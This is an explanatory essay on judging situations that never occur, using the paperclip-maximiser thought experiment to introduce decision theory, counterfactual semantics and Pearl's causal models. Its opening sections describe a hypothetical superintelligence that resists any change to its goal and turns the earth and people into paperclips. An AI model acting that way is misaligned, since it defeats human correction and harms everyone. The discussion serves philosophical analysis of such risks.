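# Judging Situations That Have Never Occurred: Would Paperclips Be Worth Making With No Humans Left?

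## What is being asked when we ask whether paperclips are worth making with nobody left?

Someone deciding whether to dam a river compares two futures for the same valley, and at most one of them will ever exist. When she decides, both are unrealised scenarios, meaning situations that have not occurred, whether or not they still could. Philosophers have asked what could make a claim about such a scenario true, statisticians how to predict what would happen in it, and decision theorists how to weigh it against the alternatives. Everyday planners do not need to separate these questions, but we do need to separate them in an odd case that writers on artificial intelligence have made standard. In that case, a machine makes paperclips, its work leaves the world without people, and we ask whether making paperclips still makes sense.

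### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip machine comes from a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). To argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. This could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no malice, and its goal does not involve them at all. A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) adds that people might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources for it.

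The origin of the example is disputed. Different versions of the wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, credit Bostrom's paper or a mention by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a mailing list around 2003. The versions also differ on the lesson. Many readers took the story to be about people who give a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. In both readings the machine ends up with a goal that hardly anyone would share, and the present question depends only on that. Paperclips are a deliberately dull choice. They carry little apparent danger or emotional load, whereas curing cancer or winning wars would bring the reader's own hopes and fears into the case.

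These descriptions differ slightly on what the machine counts. In 2003 Bostrom had it manufacture as many clips as possible. In 2012 he had it maximise the total number in its future lightcone, the region of space and time that its actions could ever affect. In the Alignment Forum entry, what counts is the number in its collection. An agent that values making clips could melt its clips down, make them again and count that as progress, while one that values how many clips exist would gain nothing by doing so.

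### Wanting clips, and wanting them for something

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) draws the same distinction. The philosopher Steve Petersen illustrates it in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) with a paperclip maximiser that may well set out to mine a great deal of ore, but cares about mining only as a source of raw material. If mining stopped helping, the maximiser would try something else. It wants the raw material in order to make paperclips, which it wants for their own sake.

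Human manufacturers do have a further reason to make paperclips. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives a version of the story in which a company automates its production because paperclips bring in income and satisfy its customers. It builds an optimiser, a system that steers towards the outcomes it ranks highest, and this one ranks worlds by how many paperclips they contain. The company valued paperclips as a means, but the optimiser treats them as an end. With no people left, the company would have no income or customers and so no reason to make paperclips, while the optimiser would still rank worlds in the same way. Much of the disagreement over whether paperclips would be "pointless" in an empty world comes from attributing the company's reasons to the optimiser, or the optimiser's goal to the company.

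It would be too quick, though, to suppose that "wanting paperclips" names one definite goal. Petersen points out how much it leaves open. Do staples count? Do clips only 20 nanometres long, which could never hold anything we would call paper? Clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use? His most pertinent case is a clip exactly like the ones on our desks which will never hold paper, because the machine is turning all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, into more clips. If an object must have a fighting chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, the maximiser becomes, as he says, "considerably less threatening". An instruction that mentions only paperclips therefore does not settle whether its object is a thing of a certain shape, a thing that somebody could use, or a thing that somebody does use. With people around, a factory can serve all three at once. Without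 them it can still turn out the shape. (A goal may also carry a condition and simply lapse when the condition fails, which is a further complication.)

### Acts, states, outcomes and numbers

Decision theory provides terms for comparing plans whose results are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces them with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her acts are the things she can do, which are to take it or leave it. The states are facts outside her control that affect how her act turns out, in this case whether it rains. An outcome is what she ends up with, such as being wet, or being dry but burdened with an umbrella. Her preferences among outcomes are non-instrumental, but she prefers one act to another only for the outcomes it may bring. Decision theory therefore also distinguishes final from instrumental goals.

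Two kinds of number go in. A probability expresses how likely an outcome is if she performs a given act. A utility expresses how much she values that outcome. The expected utility of an act *A* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that act:

EU(*A*) = Σ P_A(*o*) × U(*o*), summing over all outcomes *o*.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, so the expected utility is 5. If she leaves it, the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. According to the theory, she should take it.

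Suppose her ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but wet is now worth 2, encumbered 4 and free 8. Taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice reverses. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to settle a choice under uncertainty. To choose between a safe plan and a risky one, someone who thinks a world with people is better than a world without them also needs to know how much better it is.

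The formula does not specify what the utilities measure. Most contemporary decision theorists read them as an agent's preferences. The philosopher John Broome reads them as comparisons of objective betterness, in which case an agent could be wrong about its utilities. The formula also does not specify how finely to describe an outcome, which matters in the paperclip case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports the view that a suitable model includes in its description of an outcome everything that matters to the agent. For an agent that cares only about quantity, "ten million paperclips" is a complete description. For an agent that wants people to use the paperclips, it omits whether anyone does, so any utility assigned to it would rest on a guess.

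### Four questions in one

"Does it make sense to make paperclips with nobody left?" runs together four questions:

1. What would that world be like?
2. Does the goal of making paperclips apply there?
3. How good is that world, and by whose values?
4. What should the agent do now?

What the world would be like is a question of fact and prediction. It includes whether the factories would keep running, how many paperclips they would make, and whether anything left could use them. A paperclip company and a paperclip maximiser could agree on every detail. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* quotes Yudkowsky, who makes the same point in engineering terms. If a system can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, then connecting that answer to its motors produces a paperclip-seeker. Connected differently, the same answer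 would serve someone who wanted to keep the number down.

Whether the goal applies depends on its content, and if the goal leaves that open, facts about the empty world won't settle it. The instruction "keep the office supplied with paperclips" seems to presuppose an office, while "maximise the number of paperclips" does not seem to presuppose anything.

Whether the empty world is good is also a separate question from whether a goal applies there. The maximiser's goal applies to a planet of paperclips, even though nearly everyone would call that planet a catastrophe. Calling the planet good because the goal applies means adopting the maximiser's utilities, while calling it worthless means adopting somebody else's. Either judgement may be defensible, but whoever makes it should say whose values they are using.

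What to do now depends on the other three answers, the probabilities and the alternatives. An argument that reaches a recommendation from only one of these skips steps. For example, "Nobody could use the clips, so the machine should stop" goes from a fact to advice, and relies on the unstated assumption that the clips were meant to be used.

The four questions are different even if real minds do not keep facts and values separate. An agent might never answer one without revising its answer to another, just as a shopper might always judge price and quality together, though they are different things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that classical decision theory assumes facts and values are separate, and it calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" for relying on that assumption. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) doubt that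 a generally intelligent machine would fail to reflect on its goal. These claims are about which agents could exist, and they bear on whether intelligence and goals can vary independently.

### Two plans and a later choice

A small example with fixed numbers lets us follow the four questions separately. An agent that makes paperclips has two plans. Under the modest plan, it makes 1 million clips, and people certainly remain. Under the expansion plan, it makes 10 million clips, with a 95% chance that no people remain. If people remain, they use every clip; otherwise, the clips go unused. If nobody remains, the agent finishes the 10 million clips and must then choose whether to keep producing or stop.

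The numbers and the assumption about use are both stipulations. Real offices lose many paperclips, but the assumption ensures that any difference between clips made and clips used comes only from whether people are present.

The example does not fit the umbrella table as it stands. Rain is a state because the walker cannot affect it, but the choice of plan affects whether people remain. Using a single probability of "people remain" for both plans would therefore be a mistake. One remedy is to use the probability of each outcome given the act, as the formula already does. The probability that people remain is then 100% under the modest plan and 5% under the expansion. Another remedy is to use a fact that the agent's choice does not affect, such as what expansion would do to people.

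| | Expansion would spare people (5%) | Expansion would leave no people (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modest plan | 1 million clips, all in use; people remain | 1 million clips, all in use; people remain |
| Expansion plan | 10 million clips, all in use; people remain | 10 million clips, none in use; no people; the agent then goes on or halts |

The columns now serve the same purpose as rain did, but they have a drawback. Each heading is a claim about what would happen if the agent expanded, and the agent never expands under the modest plan.

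### Before and after

"Should the agent make paperclips in a world without people?" can refer to either of two choices. The first is between the modest plan and the expansion. The agent can still avoid an empty world, so the existence of people is part of what is at stake. The second arises if the expansion has left nobody. By then the modest plan is no longer available, and neither option brings anyone back. The agent compares an empty world containing 10 million clips with one containing more, and considers what else the extra production would use up.

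The agent's beliefs have changed in the meantime. Under the usual rule, conditionalisation, an agent that becomes certain of something adopts the degrees of belief it previously held on the assumption that it was true, so the 95% becomes 100%. That rule changes probabilities but not utilities, so a different verdict in the empty world doesn't by itself show that the agent has changed its mind about what matters. An agent's options change even if its goals never do, and Bostrom holds that it evaluates those options at each moment by their consequences for the goals it has at that moment.

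The two verdicts can therefore differ without inconsistency. An agent that cares a great deal about people and slightly values the existence of paperclips could refuse the expansion for the people's sake, yet see no reason to switch the machines off if it found itself in the empty world. Another agent might care only about clips in use, and value 10 million of them so highly that it gambled on the 5% chance. If the gamble failed, it could halt at once, because further clips would be no use to anyone. Asking either agent whether paperclips are worth making with nobody left invites a muddled answer unless we specify whether it is choosing before or after the expansion.

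Stopping is an action, and an agent will take it only if no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom illustrates this with an agent whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, for as long as no other action, including stopping, had a higher expected utility. An observer would say that the job was already finished. Similarly, the fact that nobody is left to use the clips would lead an agent to stop making them only if something in its goals gave that fact weight.

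The later choice also matters to the earlier one, because the expansion plan includes whatever the agent would do in the empty world. To compare the plans, the agent has to predict what it would do there and evaluate the result. If it then chooses the modest plan, the later choice never arises, and the agent will have judged and rejected a world it never observes.

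## When is a statement about what would happen without humans true?

An agent that rejects the expansion plan because it would leave 10 million clips and nobody to use them is relying on a counterfactual, a statement about what would be the case if something were different. The "if" part is called the antecedent, and the rest is the consequent. Because the agent never expands, nobody can observe what would have happened. Still, it seems we can be right or wrong when we say "if the agent expanded, the clips would probably go unused," and philosophers have argued for nearly eighty years about what makes such statements true.

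The "if" of elementary logic can't separate true statements about a world without humans from false ones. It makes "if A, then C" false only when A is true and C is false, so any such statement with a false antecedent is true. Because humans exist, "if no humans existed, paperclips would go unused" comes out true, but so does "if no humans existed, offices would order more paperclips than ever". *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) illustrates the absurdity with an opinion survey from the Vietnam War. Respondents must mark as true or false the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the conflict. Someone who marked it true merely because he was sure that China would stay out would be reasoning badly.

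One repair is the strict analysis, which the logician C. I. Lewis defended from 1912. On this analysis, "if A, then C" is true when C holds in every possible world (every complete way things could be) where A holds. The claim about offices ordering more clips is now false, as it should be. But there is presumably also a possible world where people are gone and robots do the filing, so the claim that paperclips would go unused is false too. Unless we can say which possible worlds count, hardly any ordinary counterfactual is true on this analysis.

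### Which facts to hold fixed

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what we have to add to an antecedent before the consequent follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses an unstruck match to explain the problem. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only because we silently assume oxygen, a dry match and not too much wind. We can't assume all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. These can't simply be the facts logically compatible with the striking, since a struck match can stay unlit. They have to be the facts that would still hold if I struck the match, but identifying them requires another counterfactual, which makes the explanation circular.

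Suppose a paperclip factory's machines are running, and they run only while a human supervisor is present. Either fact alone is compatible with there being no humans, but the two together are not. Anyone who imagines the factory without humans therefore has to give up one of them, and logic does not determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* gives a similar case, in which the room is dark and is dark only if I did not strike the match.

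### The nearest world

Stalnaker began with a procedure for deciding whether you believe "if A, then C". You add A to your beliefs for the sake of argument, adjust the others as far as consistency requires, and see whether you now believe C. Frank Ramsey had suggested something like this for people with no opinion about A, and Stalnaker extended it to people who think A is false. He then replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. "If A, then C" is true when C is true in a world that makes A true but otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

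In the formal version, a selection function *f* takes an antecedent A and a starting world *w* and returns one world, *f*(A, *w*). Writing A > C for the counterfactual:

A > C is true at *w* if and only if C is true at *f*(A, *w*).

Stalnaker put four conditions on *f*. A must be true in the world that *f* returns. If A is already true at *w*, *f* returns *w*, since no other world resembles *w* as much as *w* does. The selections must fit one ordering, so if B is true in the world selected for B′, and B′ is true in the world selected for B, the two selected worlds are the same. *f* may return the "absurd world", where every statement and its denial are true, only when A is impossible.

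David Lewis, in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973), arranged the worlds in nested spheres around the actual one, with more similar worlds nearer the centre. His truth condition has two clauses. A > C is true at *w* if and only if either

- there is no accessible world where A is true (an accessible world being one that counts as possible from *w*), or
- some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer to *w* than any accessible world where A is true and C is false.

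Lewis's wording is roundabout because he did not want to assume that a closest world always exists. If a clip is exactly 33 millimetres long, then for any world where it is longer, there is a closer one where the excess is half as great, so none of these worlds is closest. Lewis's second clause still gives an answer in this case, whereas Stalnaker's function has to return a particular world.

Lewis and Stalnaker also disagree about cases where several worlds are equally close. If nobody flips a fair coin, Lewis holds that the worlds where it lands heads are as close as those where it lands tails, so "if I had flipped it, it would have landed heads" and "if I had flipped it, it would have landed tails" are both false. For Stalnaker, *f* returns a single world, so one of the two statements is true. The principle that either A > C or A > not-C always holds is called conditional excluded middle.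 Stalnaker supported it by observing that we normally deny a counterfactual by asserting the opposite one. Someone who rejects "if Kennedy were alive, we wouldn't be in this mess" says that we would be. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking about Worlds*, adds that most of us would give "it would have landed heads" a probability of one half, which is strange if the statement is certainly false.

The dispute affects the two-plan table, with its columns "expansion would spare people" (5%) and "expansion would leave no people" (95%). If an existing fact settles the outcome and the agent just doesn't know it, exactly one heading is true and both philosophers can accept the table. If the outcome is a matter of real chance, like the coin, then on Lewis's account both headings are false, so 5% and 95% can't be their probabilities. He could still accept "if the agent expanded, there would be a 95% chance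 that nobody remained". Alan Hájek extends the worry about chance to most ordinary counterfactuals, which he concludes are false. Quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air in my office would tunnel outside if I were in there, so he rejects even "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally". A common response is that people exclude such possibilities as irrelevant in everyday conversation, but a 5% chance that humanity survives is too large to exclude.

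### More clips, with people and without

Suppose, as in the two-plan example, that people use every clip they can get. Then "if we made more paperclips, more paper would be clipped" is true, but "if we made more paperclips and no humans existed, more paper would be clipped" looks false. "We" can't mean people in the second sentence without contradiction, so the makers here are factories that can run unattended.

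Lewis orders possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. In the closest worlds, only small details differ, such as which pen a clerk picks up. A little further out, the factories run an extra shift, and people buy the extra clips and fasten more paper with them. Much further out, the factories run an extra shift with nobody alive, and the clips pile up unused. Further still are worlds without people where robots do the filing. We judge the shorter sentence by the closest worlds with an extra shift, where people are still around and more paper is clipped. Adding "and no humans existed" rules out those worlds, so we consider the unattended factories instead, where no more paper is clipped. If we also add "and robots did the filing", the consequent becomes true again.

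Strengthening the antecedent, the step from A > C to (A and B) > C, fails here, though it is valid for the "if" of elementary logic and for the strict conditional. Stalnaker's counterexample was a match that would light if struck, but not if it had also soaked in water overnight. Chaining conditionals fails too, as in this argument: if the people died and the factories ran on, there would be more paperclips; if there were more paperclips, more paper would be clipped; so if the people died and the factories ran on, more paper would be clipped. Both premises may be true and the conclusion false, because the second premise is true of nearby worlds with people in them, while the conclusion is about distant worlds with none. Anyone who defends the maximiser's output because more paperclips would be useful is reasoning in this way.

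Not everyone accepts that strengthening fails. The linguist Irene Heim noticed that such pairs sound much worse in reverse. If a speaker first says that extra paperclips would hold no extra paper if everybody were dead, then adding "if we made more paperclips, more paper would be clipped" sounds wrong, or at least in need of "assuming we're alive". Defenders of the strict analysis infer that mentioning the dead widened the range of worlds under discussion and left the logic unchanged. They still have to explain which worlds enter when the range widens, and several of them appeal to similarity to do so. They also have trouble with the unflipped coin, because being flipped does not guarantee landing heads, so on their view the probability that it would have landed heads should be zero. The debate is open, but on either view the truth of the sentence about more paperclips does not justify a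 conclusion about a world without humans.

Stalnaker used nearness to explain how evidence from this world can help us learn about another. When I wonder what would have happened if I had asked my boss for a raise yesterday, I imagine a world with the same boss and the same habits, so I can learn something about it by asking his secretary what mood he was in. By the same reasoning, records of how offices use paperclips are good evidence about an extra shift but poor evidence about a world without people, which lacks the habits that produced those records.

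### Which world without people?

"No humans existed" can describe several scenarios, and the truth of "If no humans existed, there would still be paper for the clips to hold" depends on which one is meant. If an epidemic killed everyone, the statement would be true, because offices would still have paper in their cupboards and the sheets people had already fastened would stay fastened. If a maximiser converted all matter into clips, it would be false, because no paper would be left. If our species had never evolved, it would probably be false, because there would probably be neither paper nor clips.

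Which counterfactual seems right can depend on the conversation, as in a well-known example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The bomb seems right in a conversation about his ruthlessness, and catapults in one about the weapons he knew. Stalnaker left the selection function to be settled by context. Lewis thought counterfactuals were vague, and that similarity between possible worlds was vague in the way needed to account for them. Both replies seem reasonable for conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker had in mind, but someone instructing a machine would have to specify how the people came to be missing.

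Lewis tried to say more about similarity. *Counterfactuals and Humean Reduction* (2015) describes his project as having two parts, a formal analysis of conditionals and an attempt to explain the quantities that the analysis takes for granted. In 1973 he had relied on our ordinary sense of overall resemblance. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with an example in which President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles resembles ours far more than a world devastated by nuclear war does, so ordinary resemblance makes the statement false. The same objection applies to any statement that some act would have wiped out humanity, because worlds where the catastrophe is averted always resemble ours more.

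In 1979 Lewis replied with a ranking of what matters, from most to least important:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature ("big miracles").
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations ("little miracles").
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

A world where Nixon presses the button but a short circuit prevents the war requires an extra small miracle. Even then, it does not match the actual world perfectly, because pressing the button leaves traces, such as a fingerprint and a memory, and removing them all would take a big miracle. The resulting similarity is only approximate and counts for almost nothing, so war happens in the nearest world where he presses the button.

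If we apply the ranking to "if no humans existed today", some ways for people to have disappeared count as closer to actual history than others. For everyone to vanish this morning would take an enormous miracle. A virus mutation some months ago might need only a small one, and it would leave all earlier history unchanged. Turning the planet into paperclips requires a machine that nobody has built, so it departs further from history. The default world without people would then still have plenty of ordinary office supplies, including paperclips. That is the wrong world for judging the expansion plan, under which people disappear because of what the agent did. The agent's planner should start from "if the agent expanded" and derive the absence of people from that.

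Even then, we can read the antecedent in two ways. Frank Jackson described a friend who sits on the edge of a roof and has no wish to die. If she jumped, she would be killed. Yet we might also say that if she had jumped, she would have put a net there first. The second statement is a backtracking counterfactual, which revises the past to make the antecedent more intelligible. We might similarly say that if a cautious agent had expanded, it would first have made sure that people were safe. That may be a fair remark about its character, but an agent that used it to decide whether to expand would be assuming precautions that nobody has taken. Lewis's ranking normally blocks this reading, because it keeps the past as it was until shortly before the antecedent.

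Lewis's ranking has trouble with a case from Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on heads, and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" seems true, but only if we hold fixed how the coin landed, a particular fact of the kind Lewis gave little or no weight. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Other critics attack the idea of overall similarity itself. Michael Morreau has adapted Arrow's theorem, a result about the difficulty of combining many voters' rankings into one, to argue that there is no unproblematic way to combine many respects of similarity into overall similarity. Hájek complains that science has no use for the notion. The Morgenbesser case seems the most damaging of these objections, because it rests on a clear judgement about a simple case, whereas the others do not challenge Lewis's verdicts on particular sentences.

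### Premises instead of similarity

The linguist Angelika Kratzer returned to Goodman's idea of adding premises to the antecedent. In her account, the context supplies two sets of propositions. The modal base contains those we must keep, such as laws of nature. The ordering source contains background facts that we try to keep but may have to give up. A premise set for A contains A, the modal base, and as much of the ordering source as can be added without contradiction. There may be several such sets, and A > C is true if and only if every one of them entails C.

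In the supervised factory, let the ordering source contain "the machines are running" and "the machines run only under human supervision", and let A be "there are no humans". One premise set combines A with the first proposition, and another combines A with the second. Neither "the machines would still be running" nor "the machines would have stopped" follows from both sets, so neither counterfactual is true. If supervision is a physical requirement, say because someone has to feed in the wire by hand, the rule belongs in the modal base and the machines would have stopped. Kratzer's account avoids Goodman's circle, but only because context now determines which facts to keep, as "cotenable" was supposed to do, and critics object that nobody has explained how it does so. Lewis showed in 1981 that Kratzer's logic is that of his own ordering of worlds, minus the requirement that any two worlds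 be comparable. The practical difference is that a premise-based dispute is about a list of facts, which people can write down.

### The two switches

Stalnaker, Lewis and Kratzer all have us change as little as the antecedent allows. Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion tested that assumption in an experiment they published in 2018. Participants saw a light and two switches, A and B, both up. The light is on whenever the switches are in the same position, so at the start it is on. Each participant judged one of five sentences true, false or indeterminate. A control sentence stated that the light would be off if both switches were down, which is false, and the experimenters excluded the 38% of participants who did not say so. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, report these results:

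| Sentence | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down, the light would be off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If switch B was down, the light would be off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
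| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

"A or B was down" and "A and B were not both up" describe the same possibilities, yet 69% accepted the sentence with "or" and only 22% the one with "not both". This is hard to explain if only the content of an antecedent matters. The low figure for "not both" also seems to count against minimal change. Any nearest world where the switches are not both up is either a nearest world where A is down or a nearest world where B is down. If the light is off in all of those, it must also be off in the nearest "not both up" worlds. Participants apparently also considered both switches being down, which is a bigger change than the antecedent requires and leaves the light on. Ciardelli and colleagues concluded that we should drop minimal change and proposed a theory that draws on causal models, in which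 equations specify how each variable depends on its causes.

Katrin Schulz (2019) replied with a scenario in which switch A is up, switch B is down and the electricity is off. She asked participants whether the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. On a minimal-change account it should be, because the switches are already not both up and can stay where they are. But 59% of participants rated the sentence false and 26% rated it true. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, accepted the original finding but argued that the causal theory built on it also makes several wrong predictions.

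Romoli and colleagues suspected that the word "not" explained the circuit results. They replaced the circuit with a see-saw and twin boys, Arthur and Bill, who both sit on the left and can balance it only from opposite sides. This scenario was easier to follow, and 98% of participants judged the control sentence correctly. They accepted "if Arthur was on the right, the see-saw would be balanced" far more often than "if Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced", although the two antecedents are equivalent here. Participants also chose pictures of what things would look like. Only 11% included a picture with both boys on the right when the sentence was positive, against about half when it contained "not" and three quarters when it read "not both on the left". This suggests that people consider more alternatives when the antecedent is negative. Romoli and colleagues therefore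 keep the principle of minimal change and attribute the effect to negation. The data seem to favour their account of the "not both" sentence, since simple negatives also lower agreement, but they need additional assumptions to explain Schulz's result.

"No humans" is also a negative description. None of these experiments tested it, but if it works like "not on the left", one listener may imagine silent offices while another imagines a planet full of paperclips. With a positive description, such as "everyone dies in an epidemic next year", listeners would differ less in what they imagine.

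### When the "if" could not be true

Taken literally, "if we made more paperclips and no humans existed, more paper would be clipped" is true on both Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories if "we" means humans, because no possible world fits the antecedent. Lewis's first clause makes any such conditional true. Stalnaker's theory evaluates it at the absurd world, where everything is true. Any other conditional with this antecedent is true for the same reason, including one that ends "no more paper would be clipped".

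Counterpossibles are statements about what would happen if something impossible were the case. Some philosophers hold that all of them are true, but many find this hard to accept. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have been a famous mathematician" sounds right, while "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" does not, although squaring the circle is impossible in both. Those who hold that both are true have to explain why the second sounds wrong. Timothy Williamson's explanation is that we rely on a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here. Opponents add impossible worlds, or ways the world could not have been, to the model and look for the nearest of those. They then have to say what makes one impossible world nearer than another, and if they allow even logical contradictions, almost every principle of counterfactual reasoning has an exception.

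Human extinction is possible, so most questions about an empty world avoid this problem, and an agent's certainty that it will never expand does not make expansion impossible either. A planet consisting of nothing but paperclips is a harder case. If, as Petersen suggested, a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, such a planet could not exist, because there would be no paper to hold, and every statement about what it would be like would be trivially true. Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak (2021) avoid this result by holding that when a counterpossible seems substantive, we have shifted the meaning of a word in its antecedent so that it describes something possible. On their view, someone who asks what a planet of paperclips would be worth is already using "paperclip" for a shape rather than for a thing that could hold paper.

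## How can an agent predict a situation it has never observed?

Suppose a factory made 110 paperclips yesterday, and an agent wants to know how many it would have made if no humans had existed. We may be able to use similarity between possible worlds to identify which world the question is about, but the agent can't observe that world, so it has to work out the number from what it knows about the factory. The standard method, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses a list of equations and a rule about which of them to change, instead of the vague instruction to change as little as possible.

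### Infer, change, recompute

The equations make up a structural causal model, which describes how causes and unobserved factors produce the value of each variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four ingredients:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model explains;
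- a function for each explained variable, which calculates its value from its direct causes and the relevant background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The functions run in one direction. If output depends on staff, sending the staff home changes output, but cutting output in some other way doesn't send anyone home. An intervention sets a variable to a value by outside action. To represent one, we replace the function for that variable with the chosen value and leave every other function unchanged.

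Let H be 1 if humans exist and 0 if they don't. Here are two models of the factory's daily output:

Model A: output = 50 + 50H + noise

Model B: output = 100 + noise

The noise is a background variable that averages zero and covers everything else that differs from day to day, such as the quality of the wire. In model A, half of a normal day's output depends on people, and in model B none of it does. Pearl's procedure for answering the agent's question has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

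1. *Abduction: infer the unobserved factors from what happened.* Yesterday H was 1 and output was 110. Under model A, 110 = 50 + 50 + noise, so the noise was 10. Under model B, 110 = 100 + noise, so it was again 10.
2. *Action: change the variable.* Set H to 0, whatever normally determines it.
3. *Prediction: recompute, keeping the noise from step 1.* Model A gives 50 + 0 + 10 = 60 clips. Model B gives 100 + 10 = 110.

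As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains, the actual day and the imagined one share their background factors, so the answer is about yesterday in particular. If the agent skipped the first step, it would get 50 from model A and 100 from model B, which are the averages for a day without people. The average is often the right forecast for an agent planning ahead. But if yesterday's extra 10 clips came from something lasting, like an unusually well-built machine, the forecast should include them too.

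The first step also deals with Morgenbesser's coin, which gave Lewis trouble. How the coin lands doesn't depend on whether you bet, so we infer from what happened that it lands heads, change only the bet, and conclude that you would have won.

### What production records leave open

While humans exist, H is always 1 and both models reduce to output = 100 + noise. They therefore give the same probability to any production record, however long, so updating on the record doesn't change an agent's odds between them. If the agent started with even odds, its best estimate of yesterday's output without people is (60 + 110)/2 = 85 clips, which neither model predicts. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses the phrase "history-equivalent but interventionally distinct" for such pairs.

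The agent needs more than the record to predict a situation it has never observed. Bareinboim (2025) describes a causal inference engine that takes a question, data and assumptions about the mechanisms, and returns whether the data and assumptions are enough to compute an answer. If we gave it the factory's records and no assumptions, it would have to return that the records are not enough.

The third step assumes that equations from a world with people still hold in a world without them. This is reasonable for the bending of wire, since steel bends the same way whether or not anyone is alive. It is less reasonable for the electricity supply, because people run the grid. It is also doubtful for the noise, because a jam that someone clears in five minutes is a small fluctuation today but could stop the line permanently if nobody were there to clear it. Model A could therefore be wrong about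 the first week without people even if it has been right about every day so far.

The agent may also know the form of the mechanism. If the engineering drawings show that somebody has to feed in half the wire by hand, the agent has good reason to believe in the 50H term without having seen a day when H was 0. Data alone are a poor substitute for this knowledge. If the factory makes 110 clips with 40 staff and 105 with 20, a straight line through those points predicts 100 clips with no staff. But if one of the staff has to turn a key each morning, the true figure is zero, and the agent couldn't infer that from the data.

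Finally, the agent can experiment on parts of the system. It can't remove humanity, but it can lock the factory for a weekend, disconnect it from the grid or stop the deliveries of wire. People still exist during these trials, so H stays at 1. The results apply to a world without people only if people affect output solely through what the trials remove. Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Suppose a repair crew and a repair robot can each keep the line running alone. Removing either one while the other remains doesn't reduce output. Without humans, however, the crew would be gone and nobody would service the robot, so the line would eventually lose both. To discover that, the agent would have to remove all human help and wait long enough for the robot to break.

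People rarely reason this systematically. Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that people handle new situations largely by analogy. Someone who knows what cups do has a good idea of what bowls will do, and structural causal models express this kind of transfer awkwardly at best. We might similarly use abandoned mines and unattended lighthouses to predict how a deserted factory would fare. An initial preference between model A and model B seems likely to come from analogies like these. But an analogy only helps if the cases are alike in the relevant ways, and the lighthouses may mislead because people built and maintained them. Lange and Kording also stress that more data of the same kind doesn't remove confounding, where an unobserved factor produces a misleading correlation.

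### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call Pearl's hierarchy. The levels correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | General question | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does observing one thing tell us about another? | Is output higher on days with more staff? |
| Doing | What happens if we change something? | What would output be if we sent the staff home? |
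| Imagining | What would have happened otherwise, in view of what did happen? | The factory made 110 clips yesterday with its staff. How many would it have made without them? |

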